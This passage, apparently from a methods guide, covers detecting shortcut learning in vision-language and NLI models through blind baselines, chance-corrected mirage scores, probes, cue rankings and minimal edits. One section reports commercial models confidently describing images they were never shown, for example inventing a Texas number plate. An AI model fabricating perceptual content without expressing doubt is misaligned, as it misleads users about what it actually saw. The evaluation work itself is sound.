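Question A might be how tall a refrigerator is, which a language model can estimate from general knowledge. Question B might be how many chairs are in a room, which the model can guess only after learning that the answer in this benchmark is usually "2". The s(x) ranking shows which questions a model could answer without the image, whether from general knowledge or from patterns in the dataset, while the Δs(x) ranking shows which ones become guessable because of those patterns.

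The choice of score depends on what the analysed model has trained on. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement didn't require the video. For a model trained on such questions, Δs(x) is a good guide to what it may have learned. For a model that hasn't trained on them, the zero-shot score is more relevant, preferably from the same model with its images removed.

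The questions at the top of the list are the ones a benchmark designer needs to repair, and an analyst can also learn from them what the shortcuts look like. *Watch Before You Answer* sorts correct answers given without the video into four types: hints in the wording, outside knowledge, elimination of implausible options, and imagined content that happens to match the video. But to test whether a model uses the image, the analyst should start at the bottom of the list, because the questions at the top are mostly aligned instances.

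Some questions at the bottom of the ranking are not conflicting instances. Suppose two four-option questions both score 0.05. On the first, the blind model puts 0.85 on a single wrong option, and on the second, it spreads the remaining 0.95 evenly over the three wrong options. Only the first has a shortcut that leads to a particular wrong answer. If the sighted model gives that same wrong answer, the analyst has reason to check whether it used the shortcut, whereas a wrong answer on the second question is no indication of whether it guessed. It is therefore better to sort by the highest probability that the blind model gives to any wrong option, and to record which option it was.

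The order also changes with the scoring model. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, the rank correlation between the two Δs(x) lists was 0.58, and the top 1,000 questions in each list overlapped by 59.7%. The language model and the random forest agreed even less. Of the 200 questions that the language model would have removed from VSI-Bench, only 68 were among the 1,000 chosen by the random forest, compared with about 39 expected by chance. An analyst with time for forty examples could start with those that two different blind models both get confidently wrong.

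### Testing commercial models without their images

Qwen2-7B is a proxy for the models an analyst wants to study. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading commercial models of 2025 directly: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). Each model answered the questions once with the images or video frames and once without. The instructions were the same both times, so the prompts still referred to an image when none was provided.

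The researchers' main measure is the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were near the top of that range.

"Mirage" refers to the models often describing an image they had not been given and basing their answers on it. On a separate set of 200 questions with no images, the commercial models did this more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. When asked for the number plate in a nonexistent photograph, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that it was from Texas. Visual details in a model's explanation are therefore poor evidence that it used the image to reach its answer.

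The wording of the blind test also changes the result. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues tried this. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects. They infer that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present, though they didn't examine its internal computation. A blind score should at least come from the same prompt as the sighted score. Even then, the prompt can help the model guess. Naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on the two benchmarks they checked, and the prompts behind several of the mirage scores included the name.

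### Correcting for chance

The mirage score is flawed because it counts lucky guesses as evidence of a shortcut. On a benchmark with four options per question, a model that has learned no shortcuts guesses at random without the images and gets 25% right. If it gets 50% right with the images, its mirage score is 25 / 50, or 50%, although all of its accuracy above chance comes from the images. The problem is worse on yes/no questions, where a model that gets 50% right without the images and 70% with them has a mirage score of 71%.

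Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies fixes this:

corrected score = (blind accuracy − chance) / (sighted accuracy − chance)

Both examples then score zero. Asadi and colleagues report enough counts to apply the correction to some of their results. The table assumes four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for MicroVQA.

| Model and benchmark | Blind | Sighted | Mirage score | Corrected |
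|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The effect remains after the correction but is considerably smaller. The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy gained from images in every pairing of model and benchmark. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, blind accuracy was 32.1% and the images added 36.7 points.

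Subtracting the score expected from random guessing can reverse a comparison between two benchmarks. *Watch Before You Answer* reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 48.2% of Video-MME questions and 41.0% of Video-MMMU questions from the text alone. GPT-5 was 23.2 points above the chance score of 25.0% on Video-MME, but 31.2 points above the chance score of 9.8% on Video-MMMU.

The same problem affects B-Clean, a method Asadi and colleagues propose for cleaning benchmarks. It deletes every question that at least one tested model answered correctly without the image. With three models, it deleted 77% of MicroVQA and 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³) and 58% of four-option questions. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so luck probably accounts for less than that, but many of the deleted questions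 may have had no shortcut.

GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the whole of MicroVQA to 15.4% on the questions remaining in the cleaned version, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This could happen if the text of many remaining questions suggests a wrong option and the model chooses it even when given the image. Wrong reference answers would have the same effect. It is worth reading some of these questions when looking for conflicting instances, but accuracy on them is a poor estimate of how well the model uses images.

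### When a blind model fails

A question that the blind model gets wrong can still contain a shortcut, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral and A with F meant contradiction, and the other combinations followed the same plan. Neither word alone gave any information about the label, so a model that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance. A model that saw both could use the code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

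They also found this type of shortcut in the real data. A hypothesis-only model was right on 70.1% of SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the questions the first model had failed. One of these questions had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the added noun "camera". The pair makes no sense as an inference, but children near cameras in the training data tended to be smiling, so "camera" together with "crying" suggested a contradiction.

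Text-only tests of vision-language models have the same limitation. A model that reports a hydrant because the image shows a road is using a shortcut inside the image, which no model that reads only the question can find. A low s(x) rules out only the shortcuts that this particular blind model could learn from the text.

### When a blind model succeeds

Conversely, even if a question can be answered without the image, we also can't conclude that a particular model answered it that way. The model may have used the image of the yellow banana even though it didn't need to. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this inference on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They trained one copy on full SNLI examples and another on the hypotheses alone. The hypothesis-only copy was right 70% of the time, so much of the full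 model's 91% accuracy could in principle have come from the hypotheses.

To find out whether it did, they picked examples that a simple model had got right, most of them guessable from the hypothesis. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. In one example, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that uses only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and get the new examples wrong.

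The full model got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, and a similar share of another 300 from a related task. It had evidently learned to use the premise, even though it could have done well on the data without it. Accuracy was 90% when the edit turned a contradiction into an entailment but 42% when it turned a neutral pair into an entailment. In a small group of examples, the model confidently kept its old answer after the edit. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful partial-input model is a warning that the full model might ignore the rest of the input.

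Their experiment covers one fairly small model and two related tasks, so it can't show that larger vision-language models also use their images. It does show that blind accuracy can't settle whether a model uses them. For example, Asadi and colleagues trained a "super-guesser", a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. It beat both the leading commercial models and the average radiologist on held-out questions. The benchmark must therefore contain strong hints, but the result is not evidence that any of the commercial models relied on them.

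### Comparing the two answers to one question

The analyst could run the model under study on each question with and without the image and compare the two answers, instead of drawing inferences from overall accuracy.

| | Sighted answer correct | Sighted answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind answer correct** | The model may have used the image or guessed. | The image, or the way the model read it, led the model astray. |
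| **Blind answer wrong** | The image probably supplied the answer. | If both answers are the same, the model may have ignored the image. If they differ, it responded to the image but misread it. |

Cases where the model gives the same wrong answer both times are the most useful for detecting a shortcut. If probabilities are available, the analyst can also measure how much the image raised the probability of the correct answer, which may reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. Srikanth and Rudinger compared their two copies of RoBERTa in a similar way and found that the full model was generally more confident in the correct label.

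Agreement between the two answers doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a system whose outputs barely change when the image is removed isn't basing its answers on the image. That inference isn't safe for an aligned instance such as the yellow banana. To test such a case, the analyst needs an image that calls for a different answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about models that look for errors in the records of AI agents. A partial-input test shows that a cue exists. To test whether a model follows the cue, the researchers make a minimal edit that moves the cue but leaves the error in place.

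### Looking for the effect inside the model

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to label individual responses, then looks for traces of the difference in the model's internal activations. It labels a response mirage-like if the two answers are the same and the two responses use similar words, and non-mirage-like if the response without the image mentions that the image is missing. It leaves out cases in between.

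Questions that produce mirages might differ from other questions in topic or style. To control for this, the researchers rephrased each question four times and kept pairs in which, with the same image, one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from one set of the model's activations whether the response was mirage-like. On the VQA-RAD pairs, where guessing would give about 50%, the probes reached 75% for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. A classifier given only the words of the responses scored 62% and 59%. On MMMU-Pro, the Qwen probe scored 57.8% and the word-based classifier 54.8%, a gap too small to support much of a conclusion.

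Other probes scored as high as 97% using the difference between the activations with and without the image. They may have scored this high by learning to recognise statements that the image is missing. A response counts as non-mirage-like when the blind response contains such a statement, and these probes used activations from that same blind response.

Their Prior Harnessing Index gives a more useful result for ranking. The index, which is similar to PVI, measures how much the question raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". On VQA-RAD, Ovis2.5-2B gave more mirage-like responses when the index was low (a correlation of −0.36). A text-based ranking would have placed these questions among those that need the image, but the model answered them much the same way without it.

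Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, the text contains too little information to answer from, so the model forms something like a false picture and answers from that. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational and they didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

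*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that their labels come from a word-similarity threshold and that they never gave the models a wrong image. Its own tests add a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and an unrelated image. The wrong image from the same field is the most useful of these for an analyst. If a model makes the same diagnosis from another patient's X-ray that shows something different, this gives much stronger evidence that the image didn't determine the answer than testing the model without an image would.

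## Ranking by how strongly a suspected cue is present

A question-only model can't detect shortcuts inside the image. To find instances that test one, an analyst can propose cues that the model being analyzed might rely on, build a detector that scores how strongly each cue is present in an instance, and rank the instances by that score.

Suppose the instances are photographs of hydrants and the suspected cue is a road. The detector might give a score of 0.92 to a street scene, 0.35 to a park with a path at its edge, and 0 to a warehouse. After sorting, the street scenes (aligned instances) are at the top and the warehouses (conflicting ones) are at the bottom. Comparing the two ends gives a measure called the spurious gap:

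spurious gap = accuracy where the cue is strongly present − accuracy where it is absent

For photographs without a hydrant, the conflicting instances are at the top instead.

### Cues found inside an image classifier

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) looked for cues inside a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last layer before a classifier's output contains numbers called neural features, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these features, so a feature's average contribution is its average activation on that class multiplied by its weight. The researchers took the five features that contributed most to each class, which gave 5,000 class-feature pairs.

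Five workers then judged whether the feature in each pair focused on the object itself, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, heatmaps of the responsible regions, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the pattern. Some votes were close. For one feature of the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, three workers saw the mountain and two saw the animal. Workers identified 630 spurious features, meaning ones that respond to something irrelevant to the class, across 357 classes. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, a feature that responds to flowers is relevant to daisies but not to monarch butterflies.

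The spuriosity of an image x in class c is the average activation of these features after standardisation:

spuriosity(x, c) = (1 / |S(c)|) × Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The sum runs over S(c), the set of features judged spurious for the class. The activation of feature i on the image is rᵢ(x), and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. If an otter photograph is 1.2 standard deviations above average on one water feature and 0.4 above on another, its spuriosity is 0.8. A photograph with values of 2.4 and −0.8 also scores 0.8, even though its second cue is weaker than average. An analyst who wants to test one particular shortcut should therefore rank by that feature alone.

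This approach can reveal cues that nobody had proposed. Researchers often use Celeb-A, a set of celebrity portraits, to study gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. Wang and colleagues trained only a new final layer on their existing features, which takes minutes, and found features that responded to faces instead of hair. The images that activated these features most and least also differed by race. A model might therefore associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on people with brown skin and blond hair, though the researchers did not measure a performance gap for this cue.

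### Ten images at each end

The researchers measured spurious gaps by comparing accuracy on the 10 highest-ranked and 10 lowest-ranked validation images in each of the 357 classes. They tested 89 models from 2022 or earlier, and every model was less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, by roughly 10 to 30 points on average.

An average over 357 classes uses 3,570 images at each end, so it is fairly precise. The gap for a single class uses only 20 images. Suppose a model is right on 9 of the 10 highest-ranked images and 7 of the 10 lowest-ranked. The gap is 20 points, and its standard error is:

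√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.17, or 17 points

The 95% interval is roughly −14 to 54 points, so this result is weak evidence about the class. With the same accuracies, 100 images at each end would reduce the standard error to about 5.5 points. But ImageNet has only about 50 validation images per class, and using more of them brings in images from the middle of the ranking, where the cue is neither clearly present nor clearly absent.

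Testing many models on the same 20 images doesn't solve the problem, because most of them are likely to get a blurred or mislabelled image wrong. One of the paper's main conclusions is that a model's training data affects its shortcuts far more than its design or training method does. Wang and colleagues infer this because the variance of the gap was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models, and the class gaps of any two models had an average correlation of 0.69. They may be right, but some of the agreement could come from testing the models on the same few difficult images. Measuring two models' gaps on different halves of the images would help to separate the two explanations.

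A retraining experiment gives further evidence that the ranking is useful. The researchers retrained the final layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each class, stopping once the gap fell below 5 points. Overall accuracy dropped by only 1 to 3 points. Training on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, and neither did training on images the model had originally misclassified, which also reduced overall accuracy substantially. The researchers suggest that the misclassified images worked poorly because errors have many causes, including wrong labels. For an analyst too, a list of a model's errors is a poor substitute for a list of conflicting instances.

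### When the cue lowers accuracy

In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, so the models did worse when the cue was strongly present. Chance may explain some of the smaller negative gaps, but probably not the one for the class "car wheel", where average accuracy was 54.2 points lower at the high end. The cue for this class is the metal body of a car. ImageNet has separate classes for several kinds of car, so a model may name the car instead of the wheel when a picture shows the whole vehicle. Many other cues could cause the same kind of conflict, since 63.8% of the spurious features were relevant to the object in some other class.

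Naming the car may not be a mistake, because ImageNet gives each photograph one correct label even if it shows several objects. Wang and colleagues therefore checked their rankings against ReaL, a newer set of labels that records every class present in an image. For the five classes with the most negative gaps, each with about 50 images, 80% of the images in the top tenth of the ranking (roughly 20 of 25) contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth (roughly 2 of 25).

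These five classes are extreme cases. Across all classes with a gap below −20 points, 42% of the high-ranked images contained several objects, compared with 14% of the whole validation set. Even so, ranking by a cue clearly can group images with questionable labels at one end, because an image with a very prominent cue may really be a picture of the cue. If the gap is negative, the analyst should look at the highest-ranked images before drawing conclusions about the model.

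Images at the two ends of the ranking can also differ in ways other than the cue. For example, one cue for the class "lighter" is a flame in the dark. Lighters ranked low for this cue are much easier to see, so comparing the two ends mixes the effect of the flame with the effect of poor visibility.

### Cues proposed by a language model

Wang and colleagues found no cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes, and their method needs people to interpret the features. In SpurLens, Hosseini and colleagues use other models for both jobs. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target. Further prompts filter out unsuitable suggestions, such as a laptop's screen, which is part of the target, or sunlight, which has no clear outline.

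OWLv2, an object detector that can search for anything described in words, then checks every image for the remaining cues. An image's score for a cue is the detector's highest confidence that some region shows it, or zero if it finds none. Many images can tie at zero, and the analyst should choose among them at random so that file order doesn't affect which ones are chosen.

For each cue, the researchers take the K images with the highest scores and the K with the lowest, where K is 50 or 100. They ask the model in three different wordings whether the target is in the picture and average its answers. They compute one gap for images that contain the target and another for images that don't:

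PA gap = P("yes" | target, cue) − P("yes" | target, no cue)

HR gap = P("yes" | no target, cue) − P("yes" | no target, no cue)

PA stands for perception accuracy and HR for hallucination rate, which is how often the model reports an object that isn't there.

GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, recognised 88.0% of objects in COCO photographs when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent, a PA gap of 20.4 points. On ImageNet photographs without the target, its hallucination rate was 5.2% with the cue and 0.2% without it. The HR gap is only about 5 points, but the rate is 26 times higher with the cue because the model almost never hallucinated without it.

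The newest model tested was Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. On 100 ImageNet classes, it recognised 97.0% of objects with the cue and 83.3% without, and its hallucination rates were 18.8% with the cue and 1.9% without. Its 2024 predecessor, Qwen2-VL, had smaller gaps on the same classes, with recognition rates of 98.4% and 91.7% and hallucination rates of 12.1% and 0.5%. The method selects the strongest cue separately for each model, and Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to compare models directly, so the larger gaps don't show that the newer model relies more on context.

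Warning a model about the cue made little difference. When the prompt named the strongest cue and explained that it didn't settle whether the target was present, Llama-3.2's PA gap on one set of images fell from 10.4 to 9.6 points. Simple classifiers trained on the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder, the part that processes the picture before the language model uses it, had gaps about as large on average as the full model's. So part of the problem probably arises in the encoder, where a prompt can't fix it.

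Annotators also checked the detector on the 10 highest-ranked and 10 lowest-ranked images for 45 classes. They agreed with it on 93% of the images for COCO and 89% for ImageNet. Agreement was lowest at the top of the ImageNet rankings, where they disagreed with 16% of the detector's judgements. In a second check, people labelled the cue for 20 pairs of object and cue, and the gaps calculated from their labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the original gaps. The detector therefore seems good enough to separate images by cue.

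An HR gap also depends on the labels being right about the target's absence. If a photograph contains an unlabelled keyboard, a model that correctly reports it will appear to be hallucinating. The researchers dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from this part of the COCO analysis because these objects often appeared in photographs without being labelled. Ranking by cue makes the problem worse, because a picture with a desk and a monitor is more likely to contain an unlabelled keyboard.

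### Choosing the largest of many gaps

SpurLens calculates a gap for every cue and reports the largest, which inflates the result. Suppose a model recognises a target 90% of the time, whatever else is in the picture. With 100 images at each end of the ranking, the measured gap for any one cue has a standard error of 4.2 points. The largest gap among 16 independent cues would then average about 7.5 points, even though every true gap is zero.

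Hosseini and colleagues address this with a random baseline. For each class and model, they put the images in random order 16 times and kept the largest PA gap. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the results. The table compares the baseline with the gaps they reported, in percentage points. HardImageNet is a set of 15 ImageNet classes known for strong cues.

| Model (all 2024) | COCO, selected cue | COCO, random | HardImageNet, selected cue | HardImageNet, random |
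|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

The selected cues produced larger gaps than the random orderings in every comparison, so selection alone doesn't explain the gaps. But random orderings produced gaps more than half as large on COCO, and nearly as large for Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet. The 0.6-point difference for Qwen2-VL, over 15 classes, is very weak evidence that the cues affected it. The paper gives no random baseline for Qwen3.5-9B, so it's unclear how much of that model's gap comes from selection.

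The baseline is approximate because it uses 16 random orderings, while GPT-4 starts with 32 cues and the filters remove a varying number. If all 32 survived and were independent, the expected maximum by chance would be about 17% higher. But cues such as roads and pavements tend to appear together, which reduces the number of independent attempts. An analyst also cannot subtract the baseline from the reported gap, because selection inflates the result less when one cue has a much stronger effect than the rest. It would be cleaner to choose the cue using half of the images and measure its gap on the other half.

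Selection also affects the comparison between SpurLens and an older ranking based on neural features. On HardImageNet, the older ranking gave gaps of 5.8 to 12.1 points, smaller than the SpurLens gap for each of the four models. Hosseini and colleagues present this as evidence that SpurLens is more effective, but it could pick the largest of many gaps for each class, while the older method had only one ranking.

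### Rules that can be run on text

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) apply the same general approach to text and check each cue on held-out data. Most of their experiments use MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which McCoy and colleagues counted conflicting examples. They gave GPT-4o small batches of pairs without labels and had it propose patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One pattern checks whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "no" or "never", and another checks whether the two sentences share more than two words.

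A yes-or-no rule for detecting a cue divides the examples into two groups but doesn't rank them within each group. If the rule is based on a quantity, such as the number of shared words, the analyst can sort by that quantity instead.

GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and 172 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty code. They ran these on 5,000 examples and tested whether each rule was associated with a label. A rule had to pass the test on 70% of the examples, with a correction for the large number of rules, and again on the remaining 30%.

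They measured the association with an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. When the second sentence contained a negation, 53% of the pairs were contradictions, or odds of 1.13 to 1. The odds ratio was 2.86, so the odds for the other pairs were about 0.39 to 1, or 28% contradictions.

Rules can capture patterns that a list of suspicious words would miss. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten rules without using the dataset's demographic annotations, and those rules included mentions of six of the eight annotated groups.

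This part of the method doesn't require a model to analyse, so it can also be used to look for patterns in a dataset. The researchers tried it on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one section, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the safety section, apologetic language was associated with the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 25.5. The apologetic language may not be a shortcut, since declining is often the right response to an unsafe request. These results suggest cues to investigate, but they aren't evidence that any model uses them.

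### From association to use

For MNLI, the researchers selected ten rules and tested two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). They first screened the rules on conflicting instances. For the negation rule, these are pairs that have a negation in the second sentence but are not contradictions. A model that relies on negation should call these pairs contradictions more often than it does when there is no negation. All ten rules passed the screening on both models.

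This still falls short of showing that the cue causes the errors. A neutral pair with a negation may really be closer to a contradiction than most neutral pairs are, in which case a model could confuse the two without using the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore made minimal edits. GPT-4o rewrote each example to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same. The rule itself confirmed that the cue was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label of the new pair without seeing the intended one. The effect of an edit is:

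Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

Here "label" means the label that the cue suggests. If removing "never" lowers a model's probability of contradiction from 0.80 to 0.65, Δp is −0.15, a fall of 15 percentage points. A rule counted as verified if the average fall was more than 3 points and was statistically significant at the 1% level. The table shows five of the ten rules, and the changes appear to be for BERT.

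| Rule | Label suggested | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
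| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither model |

The edits verified nine of the ten rules on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Both models trained on the same examples, and so on the same associations, but apparently only BERT depended on three of them. A model doesn't necessarily use a word that predicts the label. The model may have learned something more reliable, or the word may be too rare to affect training much. The rule with the highest odds ratio, for example, applied to only 1% of the contradictions.

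A rule that fails this test may still matter. The last rule in the table had almost the same average fall as the negation rule, but only 27 edited pairs against 421. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had a power of 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. They lean towards the view that the models don't use this cue, but 27 pairs are too few to tell. The evidence that a cue isn't used is better for the three rules that RoBERTa failed, where the average changes were below 3 points in all three training runs.

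The researchers also tried the method on film reviews, where they expected the edits to have no effect. Words like "stupid" and "terrible" were strongly associated with negative reviews, but none of the 13 rules they tested on two datasets was verified. They explain that these words are not shortcuts because they are part of the opinion the model is meant to detect. Another possible reason is that an edited review has to remain negative, so it still contains other negative language the model can use. The test shows that the model didn't depend on any one list of words, but it doesn't show that the model ignored them.

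On CivilComments, the edits verified all ten rules on both models. Removing mentions of race or ethnicity lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 46 to 52 points, depending on the rule. The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so by the researchers' reasoning about film reviews, this cue shouldn't count as a shortcut. An edit can show that a model depends on a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the cue is irrelevant to the task.

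### What else an edit may change

A language model's edits often change more than the cue under study. GPT-4o normally tried to remove every listed cue it found in an example. In one pair about temples in Nepal, it deleted two uses of "all" from the first sentence and changed "neither" and "no one knows" in the second to "cannot" and "is unknown". This removed four cues at once, and the change in probability counted towards all four rules. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δp as an upper limit on the effect of a single cue. When they removed one cue at a time on CivilComments, the rule about interjections no longer passed on BERT.

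An edit may also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the original label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The failures were subtle. For example, changing "never" to "rarely" can move a pair from contradiction towards neutral. The model should then become less confident that the pair is a contradiction, but in the results this correct response looks the same as shortcut use.

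Even a small share of such errors could matter. If one edit in ten weakened a contradiction, and the model's probability rightly fell by 60 points on each, these edits alone would produce an average fall of 6 points across all edits, not far below the 7.9 measured for the negation rule. The audit looked at only five edits per rule, too few to show whether the errors were concentrated in the negation rules, where such weakening seems most likely.

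An analyst using this method could have a person check the edits that changed the model's answer most, then recalculate the average without the faulty ones. It would also help to have the same language model rewrite the examples while keeping the cue. Any change in the model's answers to these versions comes from the rewriting and gives a baseline for the real edits.

Retraining gives some support to the verified rules. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to rely less on what the rules could predict, its accuracy on the template sentence pairs of McCoy and colleagues rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. On the pairs that shared words without one sentence entailing the other, it rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, although the results varied widely between training runs. We would expect this if the rules about shared words described a real shortcut.

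### Choosing between the three methods

| | Spuriosity Rankings | SpurLens | UNMASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human labour** | People interpret five features per class, which takes 30 to 40 seconds with a suitable interface | Little in principle, though the researchers reviewed some detector results by hand | None in the main procedure; one MNLI run cost about $10 in model fees |
| **Cues it can't find** | Those outside the five strongest features of one classifier | Those GPT-4 doesn't suggest, and those that aren't visible objects, such as lighting | Those that don't fit a short rule, such as topic or style |
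| **Causal evidence** | Weak: it compares different photographs | Weak: it compares different photographs and picks the largest gap | Stronger: it compares two versions of the same text, though the edits may change other things |

The first method is the best choice when the analyst doesn't know what to look for, because the features come from a model that has learned from the data. GPT-4 proposes cues for SpurLens from the target's name alone, so it will tend to suggest things that people already associate with the object. But every SpurLens cue has a name, which makes it easy to search for the same cue in another dataset. For text, rules have this advantage too, and anyone can rerun them and get the same result.

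An analyst can also combine the methods, using a ranking to find a promising cue and minimal edits to test it. Hosseini and colleagues did something close to this with images. They removed the parts of each picture that showed the target, left the surroundings in place, and asked the models whether the target was there. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" for 35.3% of the pictures with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without one. These rates are well above its hallucination rates on unedited photographs (13.5% and 1.8%), possibly because pictures with missing parts are unlike its training images.

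This experiment still compares different photographs, because it removes the target rather than the cue. A more direct test would erase the road from the top-ranked hydrant photographs and check whether the model still finds the hydrant. Erasing a similar area that contains neither the road nor the hydrant would show how much of any change comes from the editing.

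## Reading a ranked list without being misled by it

An analyst who reads only the first forty examples in a ranking will see almost nothing but conflicting instances. If the model fails on most of them, the analyst may blame the shortcut behind the ranking too readily, because there is nothing to compare the failures with. Working through each example in a fixed order and deciding on a mixture of examples in advance helps prevent this.

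### One example at a time

The analyst should first answer the question without looking at the reference answer. If the two answers disagree, the problem may be in the dataset, since label errors tend to collect at the ends of a ranking. The review instructions in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) allow a reviewer to mark a reference answer as unverifiable, for instance when an essential image is missing. They also warn that a filename or catalogue description doesn't prove what a file contains.

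The next thing to check is the input the model received. Software may have shrunk the picture until the hydrant covers only a few pixels, or cut off the end of a long passage. In VisQA's knife example, the object detector had left out the knife.

Before seeing the model's output, the analyst then writes down what they expect the model to answer, whether it will be right, and how confident they are, because almost any answer can seem predictable afterwards. If the model misses a hydrant in a warehouse, the analyst can attribute the miss to the missing road, and if the model finds the hydrant, they can conclude that it has learned what hydrants look like.

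After looking at the output, the analyst records an explanation and a result that would refute it. A finished record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Reference answer** | "Yes" is correct. The hydrant is next to a pallet. |
| **Input** | The resized picture still shows the hydrant. |
| **Prediction** | "No", with 70% confidence, because there is no road. |
| **Output** | "No" |
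| **Explanation** | The model needs a road to recognise a hydrant. |
| **What would refute it** | The model still answers "no" after an edit adds a road, or it finds hydrants of this size in most other warehouses. |

The prediction was right, but the model would also have answered "no" if the hydrant was too small for it to recognise. The last entry lets the analyst tell these explanations apart.

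### A plan for forty examples

The following allocation suits an analyst who already suspects a particular shortcut.

| Group | Number | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instances the model gets wrong | 15 | Blaming the shortcut for every error |
| Conflicting instances the model gets right | 10 | Blaming a feature that is just as common when the model succeeds |
| Aligned instances, whatever the result | 10 | Mistaking a general weakness for shortcut use |
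| Random instances from the whole dataset | 5 | Missing large problems unrelated to the ranking |

Fifteen failures are enough to sort roughly by type of wrong answer. In CounterCount, about 77% of the wrong answers on altered images were the usual count. With a similar model, the analyst would expect 11 or 12 of the 15 failures to fit the shortcut and the other 3 or 4 to need a different explanation. A cause responsible for one failure in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among the 15.

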